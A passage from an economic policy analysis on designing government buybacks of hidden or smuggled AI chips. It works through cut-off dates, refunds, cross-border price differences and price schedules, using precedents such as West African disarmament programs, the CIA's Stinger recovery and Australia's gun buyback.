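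### A leak three months before launch

A hypothetical timeline shows how much the choice of date could matter. A government plans to open a buyback on June 1 that pays $30,000 per H100. It last updated its register of chips in large data centers on February 1. At this price, holders would turn in about 5,000 hidden H100s.

- **March 1:** A newspaper reports the plan and the price. Used H100s sell for $18,000, but their price starts to rise.
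- **March to May:** Traders buy 3,000 used H100s from registered data centers. They also buy 1,500 new ones, which factories were already making when the story appeared.
- **March 2:** A company orders another 2,000 H100s, which will take four months to make.
- **June 1:** The government announces the rules and makes its first payments.
- **Early July:** The 2,000 new chips arrive.

The table shows what the government would pay for under different rules, assuming everyone with a qualifying chip redeems it and nobody cheats. In the last row, only one hidden holder in five has papers to prove when they got the chip.

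| Rule | Chips paid for | Hidden chips among them | Cost per hidden chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cut-off date | 11,500 | 5,000 | $69,000 |
| Made by June 1 | 9,500 | 5,000 | $57,000 |
| Made by February 1 | 8,000 | 5,000 | $48,000 |
| Made by February 1 and not on the register | 5,000 | 5,000 | $30,000 |
| Acquired by February 1, with papers | 1,000 | 1,000 | $30,000 |

A manufacturing cut-off of June 1, the day of the announcement, excludes only chips ordered after the leak. Moving the cut-off to February 1 saves another $45 million because it also excludes chips in production at the time of the leak. The register makes the biggest difference, since most of the chips traders bought were old.

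The acquisition rule looks just as cheap per hidden chip, but it would fail to recover 4,000 of the 5,000 hidden chips. It is also the easiest rule to cheat. If the traders forged invoices for their 3,000 used chips and half of the invoices passed, the government would pay for 2,500 chips and spend $75,000 for each hidden chip it recovered.

Refusing to pay the traders would still leave their 3,000 used H100s in warehouses that officials may not know about. In February, those chips were in registered data centers. If the traders can't redeem them, they will look for other buyers, some of whom may want to avoid inspection. A government could limit this by requiring registered owners to get permission before reselling chips, as Plan A would. That rule needs to be in force before anyone hears about the buyback.

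Officials can't predict when the plan will leak, and by June they might not be sure when the first rumor began. The date of the last good register is a safer cut-off, even if it falls several months before the earliest known leak. A register made for another purpose, such as safety inspections, wouldn't reveal the plan. It would also give officials a clear reason for the date, which the Colombian government never offered for July 10.

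### Recent buyers who had no warning

The main objection to a cut-off date before the announcement is that it is unfair to people who bought chips for their own use. Suppose a university bought 64 new H100s in April, made in March, for $26,000 each, or about $1.66 million. Under the February 1 rule, the university would receive nothing, while someone with a smuggled H100 from 2024 would receive $30,000.

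How much the university loses depends on whether it may keep its chips. If it can still use them under inspection, it loses only the chance to sell them to the government at a good price. If the law also bans it from owning them, it loses $1.66 million, and the US Constitution would probably require compensation if the government took the chips.

One answer is to refund what recent buyers paid. The university would get its $1.66 million back, and a trader who bought chips to redeem them would make no profit. The government would also get the chips, which is better than leaving them with a disappointed trader. But a refund can encourage traders if they can fall back on it after a failed claim. Suppose a trader pays c for a chip and tries to redeem it for P, with a chance a that officials accept the claim. If officials refund c whenever they refuse, the trader's expected profit is

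aP + (1 − a)c − c = a(P − c).

If a trader whose claim fails can still get a refund, the trader gains on average whenever the payment is higher than the cost and the claim has any chance of success. With a payment of $30,000, a trader who paid $20,000 and had a one-in-ten chance of success would gain an average of $1,000 per chip and could never lose money. Recent buyers should therefore have to choose between a refund and the full payment when they apply, and anyone who makes a false claim for the full payment should lose the right to a refund.

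The refund also needs a limit, because buyers and sellers could agree to put a false price on the invoice. Officials could cap it at the normal market price on the cut-off date, which was $18,000 for a used H100 in the example. A trader who paid $24,000 after the leak would then lose $6,000 per chip. However, an innocent buyer who paid the same price would lose just as much, and officials have no simple way to tell the two apart.

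A hardship process could handle some of these cases. Officials would look at who the buyer was, when it ordered the chips and whether it had started using them. A university with an approved research grant from the previous year could show that it had planned the purchase before the leak, while a new company with 500 H100s still in their boxes would find that harder to show. If 500 buyers applied and each case took ten hours, the work would keep about three people busy for a year. Officials could also limit hardship payments to, say, 100 chips per buyer and its affiliates, so that a trader who deceived them once couldn't be paid for thousands.

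Refunds and hardship payments should cover only chips bought before the public announcement, because anyone who buys a chip after that can read the rules first.

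## Handling chips that arrive from other countries

A cut-off date keeps out new chips, but an old chip that qualifies may have been in another country a week earlier. If neighboring governments pay different prices, or only one pays, dealers will take chips to whichever country pays the most. Disarmament programs in West Africa in the early 2000s show how this can happen, although much of the evidence about guns crossing borders there is rumor.

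### Guns and fighters in West Africa

Sierra Leone, Liberia and Côte d'Ivoire had connected civil wars, and some people fought in more than one. The United Nations and Liberia's transitional government started a disarmament program there in 2003 and restarted it in April 2004. It paid each fighter $150 on leaving the camp and another $150 three months later, and offered schooling or job training. The $300 alone was more than twice Liberia's average annual income per person, according to *Dollars for Guns*, a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution. Côte d'Ivoire was due to disarm next, and fighters there expected about $900.

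In Voice of America's *Small Arms Threaten Precarious West African Peace*, Nicolas Florquin of the research group Small Arms Survey mentioned reports that weapons were leaving Liberia because fighters hoped to profit from the higher payment in Ivory Coast. He thought $900 would buy three more weapons. Fides Agency (2004), a Catholic news service, had reported that some Liberians pretended to be Ivorian fighters, while others sold their guns to real ones for a share of the $900.

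Fides Agency wrote as if Côte d'Ivoire was already paying, but a year later Voice of America still called the payment a plan. If Voice of America was right, people were moving guns for money that nobody had received yet, much as Colombian farmers planted coca for a program that didn't exist yet.

No one seems to have counted the guns carried across Liberia's borders. Mail & Guardian's *Where are Liberia’s weapons going?* (2004) mentions reports that a rebel group called Model was taking its fighters' weapons to send to Côte d'Ivoire. Its commander denied this, saying he had collected the guns because residents complained of harassment and had since returned them so that the fighters could surrender them. Diplomats regarded Côte d'Ivoire as Model's main backer, so the group could have had military reasons for sending guns there. Many Liberians believed that people were bringing guns into Liberia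 to collect the $300, though the Marginal Revolution post notes that they had no official data.

The best-documented case involves people who tried to travel from Sierra Leone to Liberia to collect disarmament payments. In June 2004, police in Sierra Leone heard that someone was organizing a group to go and disarm there, according to an officer quoted in Human Rights Watch's *Problems in the Disarmament Programs in Sierra Leone and Liberia*. They stopped a truck carrying about 40 young men who claimed to be footballers on their way to a match. The police found no weapons or ammunition and let them go, but the truck drove past the town where the match was supposed to be. Officers stopped it again near the border and took 38 people in for questioning. Several admitted that a former Liberian rebel had recruited them to enroll in Liberia's disarmament program and split the money with him and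 another commander. Some were schoolboys or other civilians, and some were militiamen who may have fought in Liberia.

The expected payments may also have encouraged fighting. A leaked UN memo blamed Liberian fighters for a massacre of more than 40 civilians in Côte d'Ivoire in June 2005, and said Ivorian militias had recruited them with promises of a place in the disarmament program. Aid workers told Human Rights Watch that some children with no experience of war had joined an Ivorian faction hoping for a later payment. These are serious claims from people close to the events, but neither source estimates how many people joined for this reason.

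### How Liberia ended up with 103,019 fighters

Liberia's disarmament program had a budget for 38,000 people. In the first week after the program restarted, it collected 782 weapons for 1,789 people, or almost one for every two. By February 2005 it had enrolled 103,019 people but collected only 28,222 working weapons, about one for every four.

A person could enter the program without a gun by handing in 150 rounds of ammunition. More than one person could enter with a larger weapon, since a rocket launcher, for example, needs someone to fire it and someone to carry the rockets. Officials had no reliable lists of who had fought, so they let commanders identify their own men. Commanders brought in friends, relatives and strangers who paid them, and sometimes kept real fighters out. One 23-year-old said that each of the 25 men in his unit gave their commander $75 of their first $150. The total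 was $1,875, more than six times what the commander could get by enrolling himself.

To cover the extra 65,000 people, the program cut its budget per person from $1,400 to less than $800 and shortened the stay in camp from 21 days to five. It was still $39 million short, which left about 47,000 people at risk of missing their training.

Nobody knows how many of the 65,000 were foreigners. Most could have been Liberians who had never fought, since the entry rule made it easy for them to enroll too. The enrollment figures therefore strongly suggest that the rule was weak, but they are poor evidence of smuggling.

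A chip buyback could avoid the ammunition problem by paying only for complete, working boards. Because it would pay per chip, recruiting 38 young men wouldn't bring in more money unless the program limited how many chips each person could redeem. Middlemen are more likely to take a share of the payments, as the commanders did. Holders of smuggled chips may not want to meet officials, and a dealer who redeems the chips for them can charge a fee.

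Such middlemen can be useful. A militia commander in Sierra Leone admitted helping 12 people who had never fought to enter that country's program, in exchange for half of what each received. But he said the 12 had searched the bush for guns to hand in, and that this "helped the guns come out faster." A dealer who knows where smuggled chips are could likewise help a buyback collect them faster.

### How chips cross borders now

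Chip smuggling is already a large business, and most of the known traffic goes to China. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimates that smugglers took about 140,000 AI chips there in 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. CNAS describes two main methods. In one, shell companies buy small batches from resellers in other countries and send them on, sometimes labeled as tea or toys. In the other, smugglers set up a real cloud company, buy large numbers of chips for it, and send some of them to China.

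Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts the total through the end of 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That would be roughly a third of China's AI computing power. Epoch AI combined two estimates:

- **Chips leaving legal channels.** Public allegations add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI reduced this to allow for false allegations and chips that never reached China, then scaled it up on the assumption that investigators and journalists had detected about a quarter of the trade. The result was 530,000.
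- **Chips on sale in China.** Multiplying the likely number of sellers by the likely sales of each gave about 700,000.

The two results are close, but they aren't fully independent, because five of the smuggling cases were used for both. The detection rate is also largely a guess, and Epoch AI's range for it is 10% to 80%.

Two cases account for nine-tenths of the computing power in the public allegations. One involves employees of the American server maker Supermicro. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025 at the defendants' direction. Many went from the United States to Taiwan and then to Southeast Asia, where a shipping firm repacked them in unmarked boxes for China. To fool inspectors, the defendants allegedly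 filled warehouses with thousands of fake servers and used a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers onto them. No court has yet tested these allegations.

The other case involves Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia could find only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. On December 8, 2026, American prosecutors added a Chinese businessman to the Supermicro case and accused him of ordering servers through his own companies to hide that the servers were for Megaspeed and customers in China, according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026).

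Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate's banking committee on December 3 that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Huang didn't say how many. In *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026), Chris McGuire calls this the most important question. A government planning a buyback wouldn't know within a factor of five how many smuggled chips there are to buy.

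### When a buyback would reverse the traffic

Smugglers carry chips to China because buyers there pay more. A buyback elsewhere would draw chips back out only if it paid enough to cover the Chinese price and the risk of the trip. Let m be the price of a chip in China, t the cost of transport, and s the chance that the smuggler loses the chip on the way. The payment P then has to satisfy

P > (m + t) / (1 − s).

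The table assumes that transport costs $1,000 per chip and that smugglers lose one chip in ten. The A100 price comes from *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* (James, 2026), which reported that old A100 servers had tripled in price to as much as $82,000, or about $10,000 per chip if a server holds the usual eight. The H100 price comes from a 2024 order, cited by CNAS, for 2,400 chips at $120 million. The B300 price is the highest that Ferreira reported in November 2026. All three prices include the rest of the server. The last column repeats the payments assumed earlier for the profit calculations.

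| Chip | Price in China | Payment needed to draw it out | Payment assumed earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | $10,250 | $12,500 | $30,000 |
| H100 | $50,000 | $57,000 | $30,000 |
| B300 | $425,000 | $473,000 | $425,000 |

A flat payment of $30,000 per chip would draw only the A100s, the oldest and weakest accelerators, out of China. If the program instead paid $15,000 per H100-equivalent, an A100 would bring in about $4,800, and even the A100s would stay.

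If the government paid $30,000 for each H100, smugglers would still take some to China to sell for $50,000. Other dealers would buy used H100s for $15,000 to $20,000 in countries with no restrictions and bring them to the buyback. To outbid the Chinese market, the government would have to pay about $57,000, which would raise the profit on each H100 from an unrestricted country to roughly $37,000 to $42,000 before expenses.

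If the payment did rise that high, the chip traffic could probably reverse direction quickly. The shipping firms and front companies already exist, and the brokers are flexible. Caijing found that people who used to run restaurants and beauty salons, sell gold or mine bitcoin had started trading B300 servers.

### Whether the seller can buy another chip

Destroying a hidden chip from abroad can be as useful as destroying one at home, since a banned training run would be just as dangerous in another country. The benefit depends on whether the person who gave up the chip can replace it.

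Suppose a program pays $30,000 each for 5,000 H100s that smugglers bring in from hidden holders abroad, for a total of $150 million. For each chip, the smugglers pay the holder $22,000, spend $2,000 on transport and keep $6,000.

If nobody can get new chips, because the factories have closed or inspectors account for all their output, the buyback leaves the world with 5,000 fewer hidden H100s. The government paid $30,000 for each, the same as it would have paid at home. Smugglers made $30 million, which is undesirable, but the smuggling will end when the existing stock runs out.

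If 4,000 of the holders spend the money on replacements, and the same smugglers deliver them at a profit of $4,000 each, the buyback has removed only 1,000 chips on net. Each of those has cost $150,000, and the smugglers have made $46 million in total. For comparison, CNAS puts the annual budget for enforcing American export controls at about $55 million.

| Share of holders who replace their chip | Hidden chips removed | Cost of each | Smugglers' profit |
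|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5,000 | $30,000 | $30 million |
| 50% | 2,500 | $60,000 | $40 million |
| 80% | 1,000 | $150,000 | $46 million |
| 95% | 250 | $600,000 | $49 million |

This assumes that the replacements are new or come from registered data centers, because the hidden stock still falls if one hidden holder buys from another. It also assumes that holders replace each H100 with another H100, which may be too optimistic. A holder who sells two H100s for $22,000 each has just enough to buy a new B200 at Stoa's price of $43,860. The B200 counts as 2.27 H100-equivalents, so the government has paid $60,000 and the holder has more computing power than before.

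At recent rates of smuggling, foreign holders could easily replace the chips they sell. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers took about 280,000 chips to China in 2025, or more than 750 a day. At that rate, they could have supplied all 4,000 replacements in under a week. So while the factories are running and the smuggling routes are open, officials should assume that a foreign holder who sells a chip can get another. The April 2026 proposal to close the factories would make foreign chips worth buying, except those that people could replace from registered stocks. Under the draft treaty or Plan A, whether foreign chips were worth buying would depend on how many new chips still got past the inspectors.

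### Paying the same price everywhere

Neighboring countries could avoid the West African problem by paying similar amounts for chips. With the transport costs and losses assumed above, a dealer who carries a chip to a country that pays $30,000 can expect to net $26,000, so a neighbor that pays at least $26,000 will not lose chips to it. The gap between Liberia and Côte d'Ivoire was much wider, with one country paying three times as much as the other.

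Governments would have to set the buyback price in a single currency. If two countries each set a price in their own money, a 15% change in the exchange rate would create a price difference of about $4,500 on a $30,000 chip, enough to cover the cost of shipping the chip to the country with the higher price.

Countries that offer the same buyback price would also need equally strict checks. Suppose two countries both pay $30,000, but one accepts 90% of illegitimate claims and the other accepts 30%. An illegitimate claim is worth $27,000 on average in the first country and $9,000 in the second, so dealers will go where the checks are weak. Liberia had this problem even within one program because staff applied the entry rules inconsistently.

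Equal prices remove the incentive to take chips from one country's buyback to another's, but people can still buy chips on the open market and redeem them for a profit. If every country paid $450,000 for a B300, enough to outbid buyers in Shenzhen, an American dealer who bought one for $69,000 would make about $380,000.

A shared program could at least accept chips in the country where they already are. If the law protects people bringing chips to the buyback from prosecution, any smuggler caught at customs can claim to be on the way there. Local collection points would remove that excuse, because no honest seller would need to carry a chip across a border. The countries would also need a common fund. Otherwise, places such as Singapore and Malaysia, which smugglers use as transit points, might have to pay for chips that other countries wanted to retire.

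### Asking where the seller lives

A country can try to keep foreign chips out by paying only its own residents. Boston had such a rule in its 2006 gun buyback, which paid $200 per gun and required proof of city residence. Ferrazares and colleagues note that most American buybacks did not. Boston also put its drop-off points in high-crime areas and advertised there. It collected 1,019 guns, all of them handguns, while a typical city program takes in 1,000 or fewer, so the rule doesn't seem to have kept many people away. Shootings fell by 30% over the next four years, but the buyback was part of a larger campaign against crime, and its contribution to the drop is unknown.

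A residence rule would have excluded the man who drove from West Virginia to Utica with his printed gun parts. It wouldn't have stopped a Boston resident from handing in a gun that a cousin had brought from New Hampshire, because the rule depends only on where the seller lives.

The profit on smuggled chips is large enough to pay for a local partner. If a foreign dealer buys an H100 for $20,000 and spends $1,000 on transport, a buyback price of $30,000 leaves $9,000 to share with a resident who redeems it. Liberian fighters gave up half of their first payment to get into the program. A similar split of the profit would give the resident $4,500 per chip for a few hours' work and leave the dealer enough to have a good reason to send more.

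Companies can acquire a residence even more easily. McGuire, citing the New York Times, writes that a new Singapore company took ownership of Megaspeed in November 2023, three weeks after the United States tightened its rules on sales to Chinese-owned firms. Four days after the transfer, Nvidia certified Megaspeed as a cloud provider. Megaspeed had no customers at the time and ended the year with $5.7 million in cash, but it later bought billions of dollars' worth of chips. It would have qualified for a buyback that required only a local company registration.

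A better test would be where the chip was on the cut-off date, but that is hard to prove for a hidden chip. CNAS recommends software that lets owners show that their chips are outside China, and Nvidia has released a program called Fleet Intelligence to help detect smuggling, according to *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026). A company that has used such software for a year could show where its chips were. Owners of smuggled chips have a strong reason not to install it, so a strict location rule would exclude the people the buyback program is most meant to reach.

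Officials can more easily show that a chip was in another country if that country shares its register of data-center chips. The buyback can then refuse any chip on that register, as it would refuse one registered at home. The Supermicro case shows how a register could be wrong. If inspectors copy the serial numbers from the stickers on fake servers in a Malaysian warehouse, the register will place the real chips in Malaysia when they are actually in Shenzhen. If someone then brings one of those chips to the buyback, staff will refuse it even though it really was hidden. Inspectors should therefore test a sample of the servers before listing them, and a chip that turns up far from its registered address should lead to an investigation.

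A residence rule can still be worth having while chip factories are running, mainly because it is cheap to administer and lets prosecutors bring an additional false-statement charge against sellers who lie about their residence. Once replacement chips are unavailable, the rule does harm by excluding foreign chips that the program should buy.

### Buying chips abroad on purpose

A government could also send its own buyers to other countries. The buyers could choose the most powerful chip models and ask where each chip came from, and no one would have to smuggle chips abroad to sell them to the government.

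Buying smuggled chips in Shenzhen would be very expensive. At the highest quoted price, 1,000 B300s would cost $425 million, more than the $313 million the White House requested for fiscal 2026 for the entire Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces American export controls. The purchases would also raise prices in Shenzhen and attract more smugglers. A trader whom Caijing followed found a seller who would sell one B300 server only if the buyer also contracted for eight more to be delivered later. A government that accepted those terms would be ordering eight more smuggled servers to take one off the market. It would also need China's consent or have to buy secretly, which would leave it with no protection against the fraud common in this market.

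The prospects are better in countries that chips pass through on their way to China. On November 16, 2026, the United States issued rules that require licenses for exports of AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. The same rules included the limits on remote access that brought thousands of B300s onto the market. A government could have bought 3,000 of them for about $207 million at the American price of $69,000 each.

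The value of that purchase depends on where the chips would otherwise have gone. If a third of them would have ended up in Shenzhen, the government would pay $207,000 for each chip it kept out of China, about half the price of buying one there. The cost per chip kept out would stay below the Shenzhen price as long as at least one chip in six was headed there. But many of the sellers are known companies, so a rule against reselling chips without permission might achieve the same result for much less.

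The new export rules also make these chips harder to replace. Nvidia has reportedly stopped shipping servers to four Southeast Asian countries, according to Stan, so a company there that sells its B300s can't simply order more. If a government bought the chips while shipments were still arriving, sellers would mostly spend the money on replacements.

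## Setting how the price changes over time

If a buyback stays open for months or years, holders have to decide whether and when to sell. Many will wait if they expect a higher price later, or if their chips earn money in the meantime. While they wait, the chips remain available for secret use.

### Selling now or waiting a year

Let P₀ be the payment today, P₁ the payment a holder expects in a year, and R the chip's earnings in between, after costs. Leaving aside interest, the holder waits if

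P₁ + R > P₀.

An H100 that rents for $2.74 an hour earns about $11,000 a year under the costs assumed earlier. The table compares a holder who rents out the chip with one who stores it unused, when the program pays $30,000 today.

| Payment expected next year | Waiting is worth, if stored | Waiting is worth, if rented out | Who sells today |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15,000 | $15,000 | $26,000 | both |
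| $20,000 | $20,000 | $31,000 | only the holder with the stored chip |
| $30,000 | $30,000 | $41,000 | perhaps the holder with the stored chip |
| $40,000 | $40,000 | $51,000 | neither |

If the buyback price is fixed, anyone with a profitable chip does best by redeeming it on the last day. To get that holder to sell now, the price has to fall faster than the chip earns money, in this case by more than $900 a month. At the early-September rent of $3.28 an hour, the same chip would earn about $14,000 a year, so the price would have to fall by nearly $1,200 a month.

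Holders of newer chips are even harder to persuade to redeem early. 정 reports that B200s rented for $6.75 an hour in September, or about $41,000 a year before costs for a chip in use 70% of the time. A $45,000 payment would have to fall close to zero within a year to make redeeming the chip now as attractive as renting it out first. But holders of smuggled chips can't advertise them openly, so many of them probably earn much less than the market rate.

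The risk of a raid also makes waiting less attractive. If the payment stays at $30,000, the holder who rents out an H100 will sell now only if the chance of losing it to a raid before next year's redemption is above 37%. A $20,000 fine on top of the loss lowers that threshold to 22%.

### How quickly chips lose value

Owners of aging machines usually have a reason to sell early, because the machines lose value. *DumpsterCluster* (2026), a paper about running AI models on discarded accelerators, tracked second-hand prices for two Nvidia chips. By March 2026 the A100 with 40 gigabytes of memory had fallen to $1,900, which is 84% below its launch price and a decline of about 27% a year. The older V100 had fallen to $60, a drop of 99.4%, or about 48% a year. For new chips, *To Store or To Regenerate?* (2026) estimates that the price of a given amount of computing power falls by 30% a year.

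A fixed buyback price protects holders from this loss, but it also lets dealers make more profit each year as chips get cheaper. If a used H100 costs $18,000 now and loses 30% of its value in a year, a dealer who redeems one for $30,000 makes $12,000 today and $17,400 next year. Officials therefore have to keep lowering the price list to stop dealers' profit from growing. Even a cautious price can become too high. At $15,000 per H100-equivalent, an A100 would redeem for about $4,800, which looked safe when A100s cost $6,250. If a dealer can buy one for $1,900, the same price would earn them about $2,900.

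But chips don't always lose value on schedule. H100 rents rose by nearly 60% in the year to November 2026, according to 星島日報's *英偉達股價腰斬 舊款芯片租金反升六成* (2026), though some analysts thought tighter credit might explain the rise. Ornn, which sells data on chip prices and so has an interest in this market, argues in *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* that older chips stay useful because people can run freely downloadable AI models on them cheaply. The companies that own the most chips spread the cost over five or six years, as *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) notes, but some of their investors disagree with them about how long accelerators last.

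Traders hold on to stock when they expect prices to rise. In July 2026, Chinese shops stockpiled graphics cards as prices jumped by up to 20%, according to TechSpot's *Graphics card prices jump by up to 20% in China* (2026). If a buyback's payment automatically rose with the market price, chip holders would have the same reason to wait.

### The CIA's offer for its own missiles

The closest precedent for buying back scarce, powerful equipment from people who might wait to sell is an American program in Afghanistan. Starting in 1986, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) gave about 1,000 Stinger shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missiles to Afghan rebels fighting the Soviet army. After the Soviet army left in 1989, the CIA tried to buy back the unused missiles before terrorists could fire them at airliners.

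Congress set aside $10 million in 1990 to buy back Stinger missiles, and in 1993 the CIA asked for another $55 million. *Blunders Alleged in Plan to Recover U.S. Stingers* (Roanoke Times, 1994) reports that by March 1994 Congress had authorized more than $65 million, about twice what the missiles originally cost, yet the CIA had recovered only a fraction of them. The CIA was then offering $68,000 per missile, so $65 million would have bought about 950 Stingers, far more than the rebels still had. A shortage of money therefore doesn't explain why the CIA recovered so few.

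The offers were already generous. Schmetzer's *CIA Buying Back Missiles It Once Gave Away* (1992) reported that the CIA would pay up to three and a half times a Stinger's original cost of $20,000. The Afghan commander Abdul Haq told him that Stingers were selling for $50,000 to $70,000, but that most commanders kept them because "you lose prestige if you get rid of them for money." A spokesman for Hezb-e-Islami, which had probably received the most Stingers, said the group still needed them to fight, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *As Afghan War Funding Dries Up, Weapons Flood Pakistani Market*.

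Prices had risen by November 1993, when *Deadly stinger a Black Market favorite* (Hanley, 1993) cited Pakistani press reports that Afghans were getting more than $200,000 per missile in Pakistan's arms markets, about three times the CIA's offer. StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2001) says the buyback drove up the black-market price, but gives no evidence.

Contemporary reports suggest other possible causes. Schmetzer's sources linked the higher prices to the end of American and Soviet arms supplies, which would have made Stingers scarcer even without a buyback. Arms dealers also told the Christian Science Monitor in January 1992 that Stingers had sold for about $80,000 since the mid-1980s, so prices may have been high before the CIA started buying. All of these figures come from dealers, commanders and unnamed officials. A buyer with $65 million plausibly pushed up the price of a few hundred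 missiles, but nobody has measured by how much.

There is better evidence that the CIA's own offers rose. They reached $100,000 during the 1990s, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Troops Could Face Missiles U.S. Sent Afghanistan in ‘80s*. After the September 11 attacks in 2001, American forces resumed the effort and paid $120,000 each for 26 missiles, compared with $65,000 in the early 1990s, according to a source close to the deals quoted in Dawn's *26 stingers retrieved 200 still missing*. An owner who waited ten years for the higher price gained about 6% a year, little more than a bank might have paid in interest, but also had a working weapon for most of that time.

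The offers continued in January 2005, when Afghanistan's intelligence service announced that it would buy Stingers whether or not they worked, according to The Himalayan Times' *Kabul to buy US-made Stinger missiles*. So an owner who had refused every offer for 15 years could still sell a missile, even if its battery was dead.

Schroeder explains in *Global efforts to control MANPADS* that the missiles spread widely because the CIA had handed them to rebel groups it had little direct control over. A similar program in Somalia recovered 41 of the 43 missiles that Eritrea had given to a single warlord. Smuggled chips are scattered among many owners, like the Afghan missiles. They also earn rent, which Stingers didn't, so chip owners have a stronger financial reason to wait before selling. But few people would lose prestige by selling an H100, and a government with working courts can threaten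 to seize it.

### When buyers expect to be paid later

People who don't yet own a chip may also think about future payments. Mullin (2001), in *Will gun buyback programs increase the quantity of guns?*, argued that an expected buyback lowers the cost of owning a gun and can therefore increase the number of guns people own.

A gun lasts for years and can be resold. Suppose a buyer pays $100 for a gun that will be worth $40 in two years, so owning it until then costs $60. If the buyer expects the police to pay $70 for it, the cost drops to $30, and some people who wouldn't have bought a gun for $60 will buy one for $30. The total number of guns rises if these extra purchases outnumber the guns that the buyback removes.

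For this to happen, buyers have to expect another buyback and consider resale when they buy. The buyback also has to pay more than the gun's ordinary resale value, and shops have to be able to supply more guns without raising prices much. Reuter and Mouzos, in *Australia*, make a similar argument, comparing a buyback to a guaranteed minimum price. They add that even a short program suggests the city might run another. They present this as a risk but don't measure it. The effect is probably small when a city pays $50 for a gun, because few people choose a pistol with that payment in mind.

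Chip buyers are more likely to behave as the theory predicts, since most are businesses that already estimate resale values. A company that buys a used H100 for $18,000 and expects it to be worth $12,600 a year later would expect to lose $5,400. If the company sees a one-in-four chance that a buyback will pay $30,000 by then, its expected loss falls to $1,050. If it sees an even chance, it expects to gain $3,300, before counting any rental income.

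Clark, Munro and Sumaila found a similar problem with fishing boats in *Subsidies, Buybacks, and Sustainable Fisheries* (2005). Governments sometimes pay to scrap boats when a fleet has grown too large for the fish stock. Fishing boats have few other uses, so an investor who builds too many would normally be stuck with them. Investors who foresee a buyback expect to get some of their money back, so they build a larger fleet. In the paper's model, this response can cancel the benefits of removing boats. Accelerators have few uses outside AI and similar heavy computing, so repeated chip buybacks could similarly protect investors from some of the losses of overbuilding.

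Manufacturers may respond too. *Gun Buybacks and Firm Behavior* studies gun buybacks using the theory of a monopolist whose product lasts for years. In that theory, the monopolist's old products compete with its new ones, so if a government pays to scrap the old ones, the monopolist can sell more new ones or charge more for them. Buyers will also pay more for a new product they can later redeem. Nvidia has a large enough share of the accelerator market for this to matter. Every used H100 that a government shredded would leave one fewer cheap alternative to a new chip, even if Nvidia never redeemed a chip itself.

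### Buying once and banning replacements

Australia ran a very different program after a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur, Tasmania, in April 1996. The federal and state governments banned semi-automatic rifles and some types of shotgun, and paid owners to surrender them. In 1996 and 1997, people handed in 643,726 banned guns, about a fifth of all the guns in the country, for about A$320 million, or roughly A$500 each.

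An expert committee wrote one price list, based on market value, and every state used it so that owners couldn't shop around for a better price. Some payments still attracted criticism. The Northern Territory paid A$20,000 each for 22 aircraft cannons from the Second World War, and critics asked whether these had ever threatened public safety. Reuter and Mouzos, citing the national audit office, report that gun dealers received A$50 million, including compensation for stock that had lost value.

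New Zealand followed a similar plan in 2019, after a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch. It banned most semi-automatic guns and set a base price for each model. Owners received 95% of that price for a gun in new or nearly new condition, 70% for a used one and 25% for one in poor condition. In 2020 the country's Auditor-General reported that police had paid about NZ$102 million for about 61,000 guns and a large number of parts. The audit found that police had managed the program well, but that running it could cost up to NZ$35 million, nearly twice the original estimate. Nobody knew what share of the banned guns owners had handed in, because the country had no full register of them.

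Administering a buyback can cost much less than the compensation. When Britain bought back about 162,000 handguns in 1997, it spent £8 million on running the program and about £90 million on compensation. A chip buyback would have far fewer models to price, but testing the chips would be more complicated.

Leigh and Neill (2010), in *Do Gun Buybacks Save Lives?*, explain why Australia's program differed from American ones. Keeping a banned gun was illegal, and owners couldn't easily replace it with a similar one because Australia has no land borders and its only gun manufacturer sold almost nothing to the public. Import figures support this explanation. Imports of rifles and shotguns rose from about 34,000 in 1995 to about 59,000 in each of the next two years. Some owners probably bought permitted guns as replacements, but the increase totals about 50,000 guns, less than a tenth of the number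 surrendered.

The ban also removed most of the reason to wait. After September 1997, an owner of a banned gun couldn't legally use it, sell it or get paid for it. Later amnesties let people surrender guns without punishment but offered no money. A four-month amnesty in New South Wales in 2001 brought in 5,772 guns, compared with about 155,000 banned guns there during the buyback. Most willing owners had already sold by then, so the comparison doesn't show how many more guns a second payment would have attracted.

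In the state of Victoria, about 20% of the 210,000 banned guns that people handed in, or roughly 42,000, were unregistered, so the government hadn't known about them. This is encouraging for a program that hopes to find unaccounted-for chips, although many of the owners were probably farmers and hunters who had never registered their guns. Smugglers are less likely to respond to a market-value offer. Police data from New South Wales suggest that criminals there paid at least four times the legal price for most types of gun.

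A ban on owning unregistered AI chips would reproduce only part of Australia's situation. Officials would also need to stop holders from buying replacements, either by closing the factories or by tracking every new chip.

### Choosing a price schedule

A hypothetical one-year program targets 5,000 hidden H100s, of which 3,000 earn $11,000 a year each and 2,000 sit in storage. The program pays $30,000 per chip in the first month. The figures in the table are for holders who know the schedule, trust the government and sell when it pays them most.

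| Schedule | Payment in the last month | Chips redeemed in the first month | Total payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | $30,000 | 2,000 | $150 million |
| Falls by $1,000 a month | $19,000 | 5,000 | $150 million |
| Rises by $1,000 a month | $41,000 | none | $205 million |

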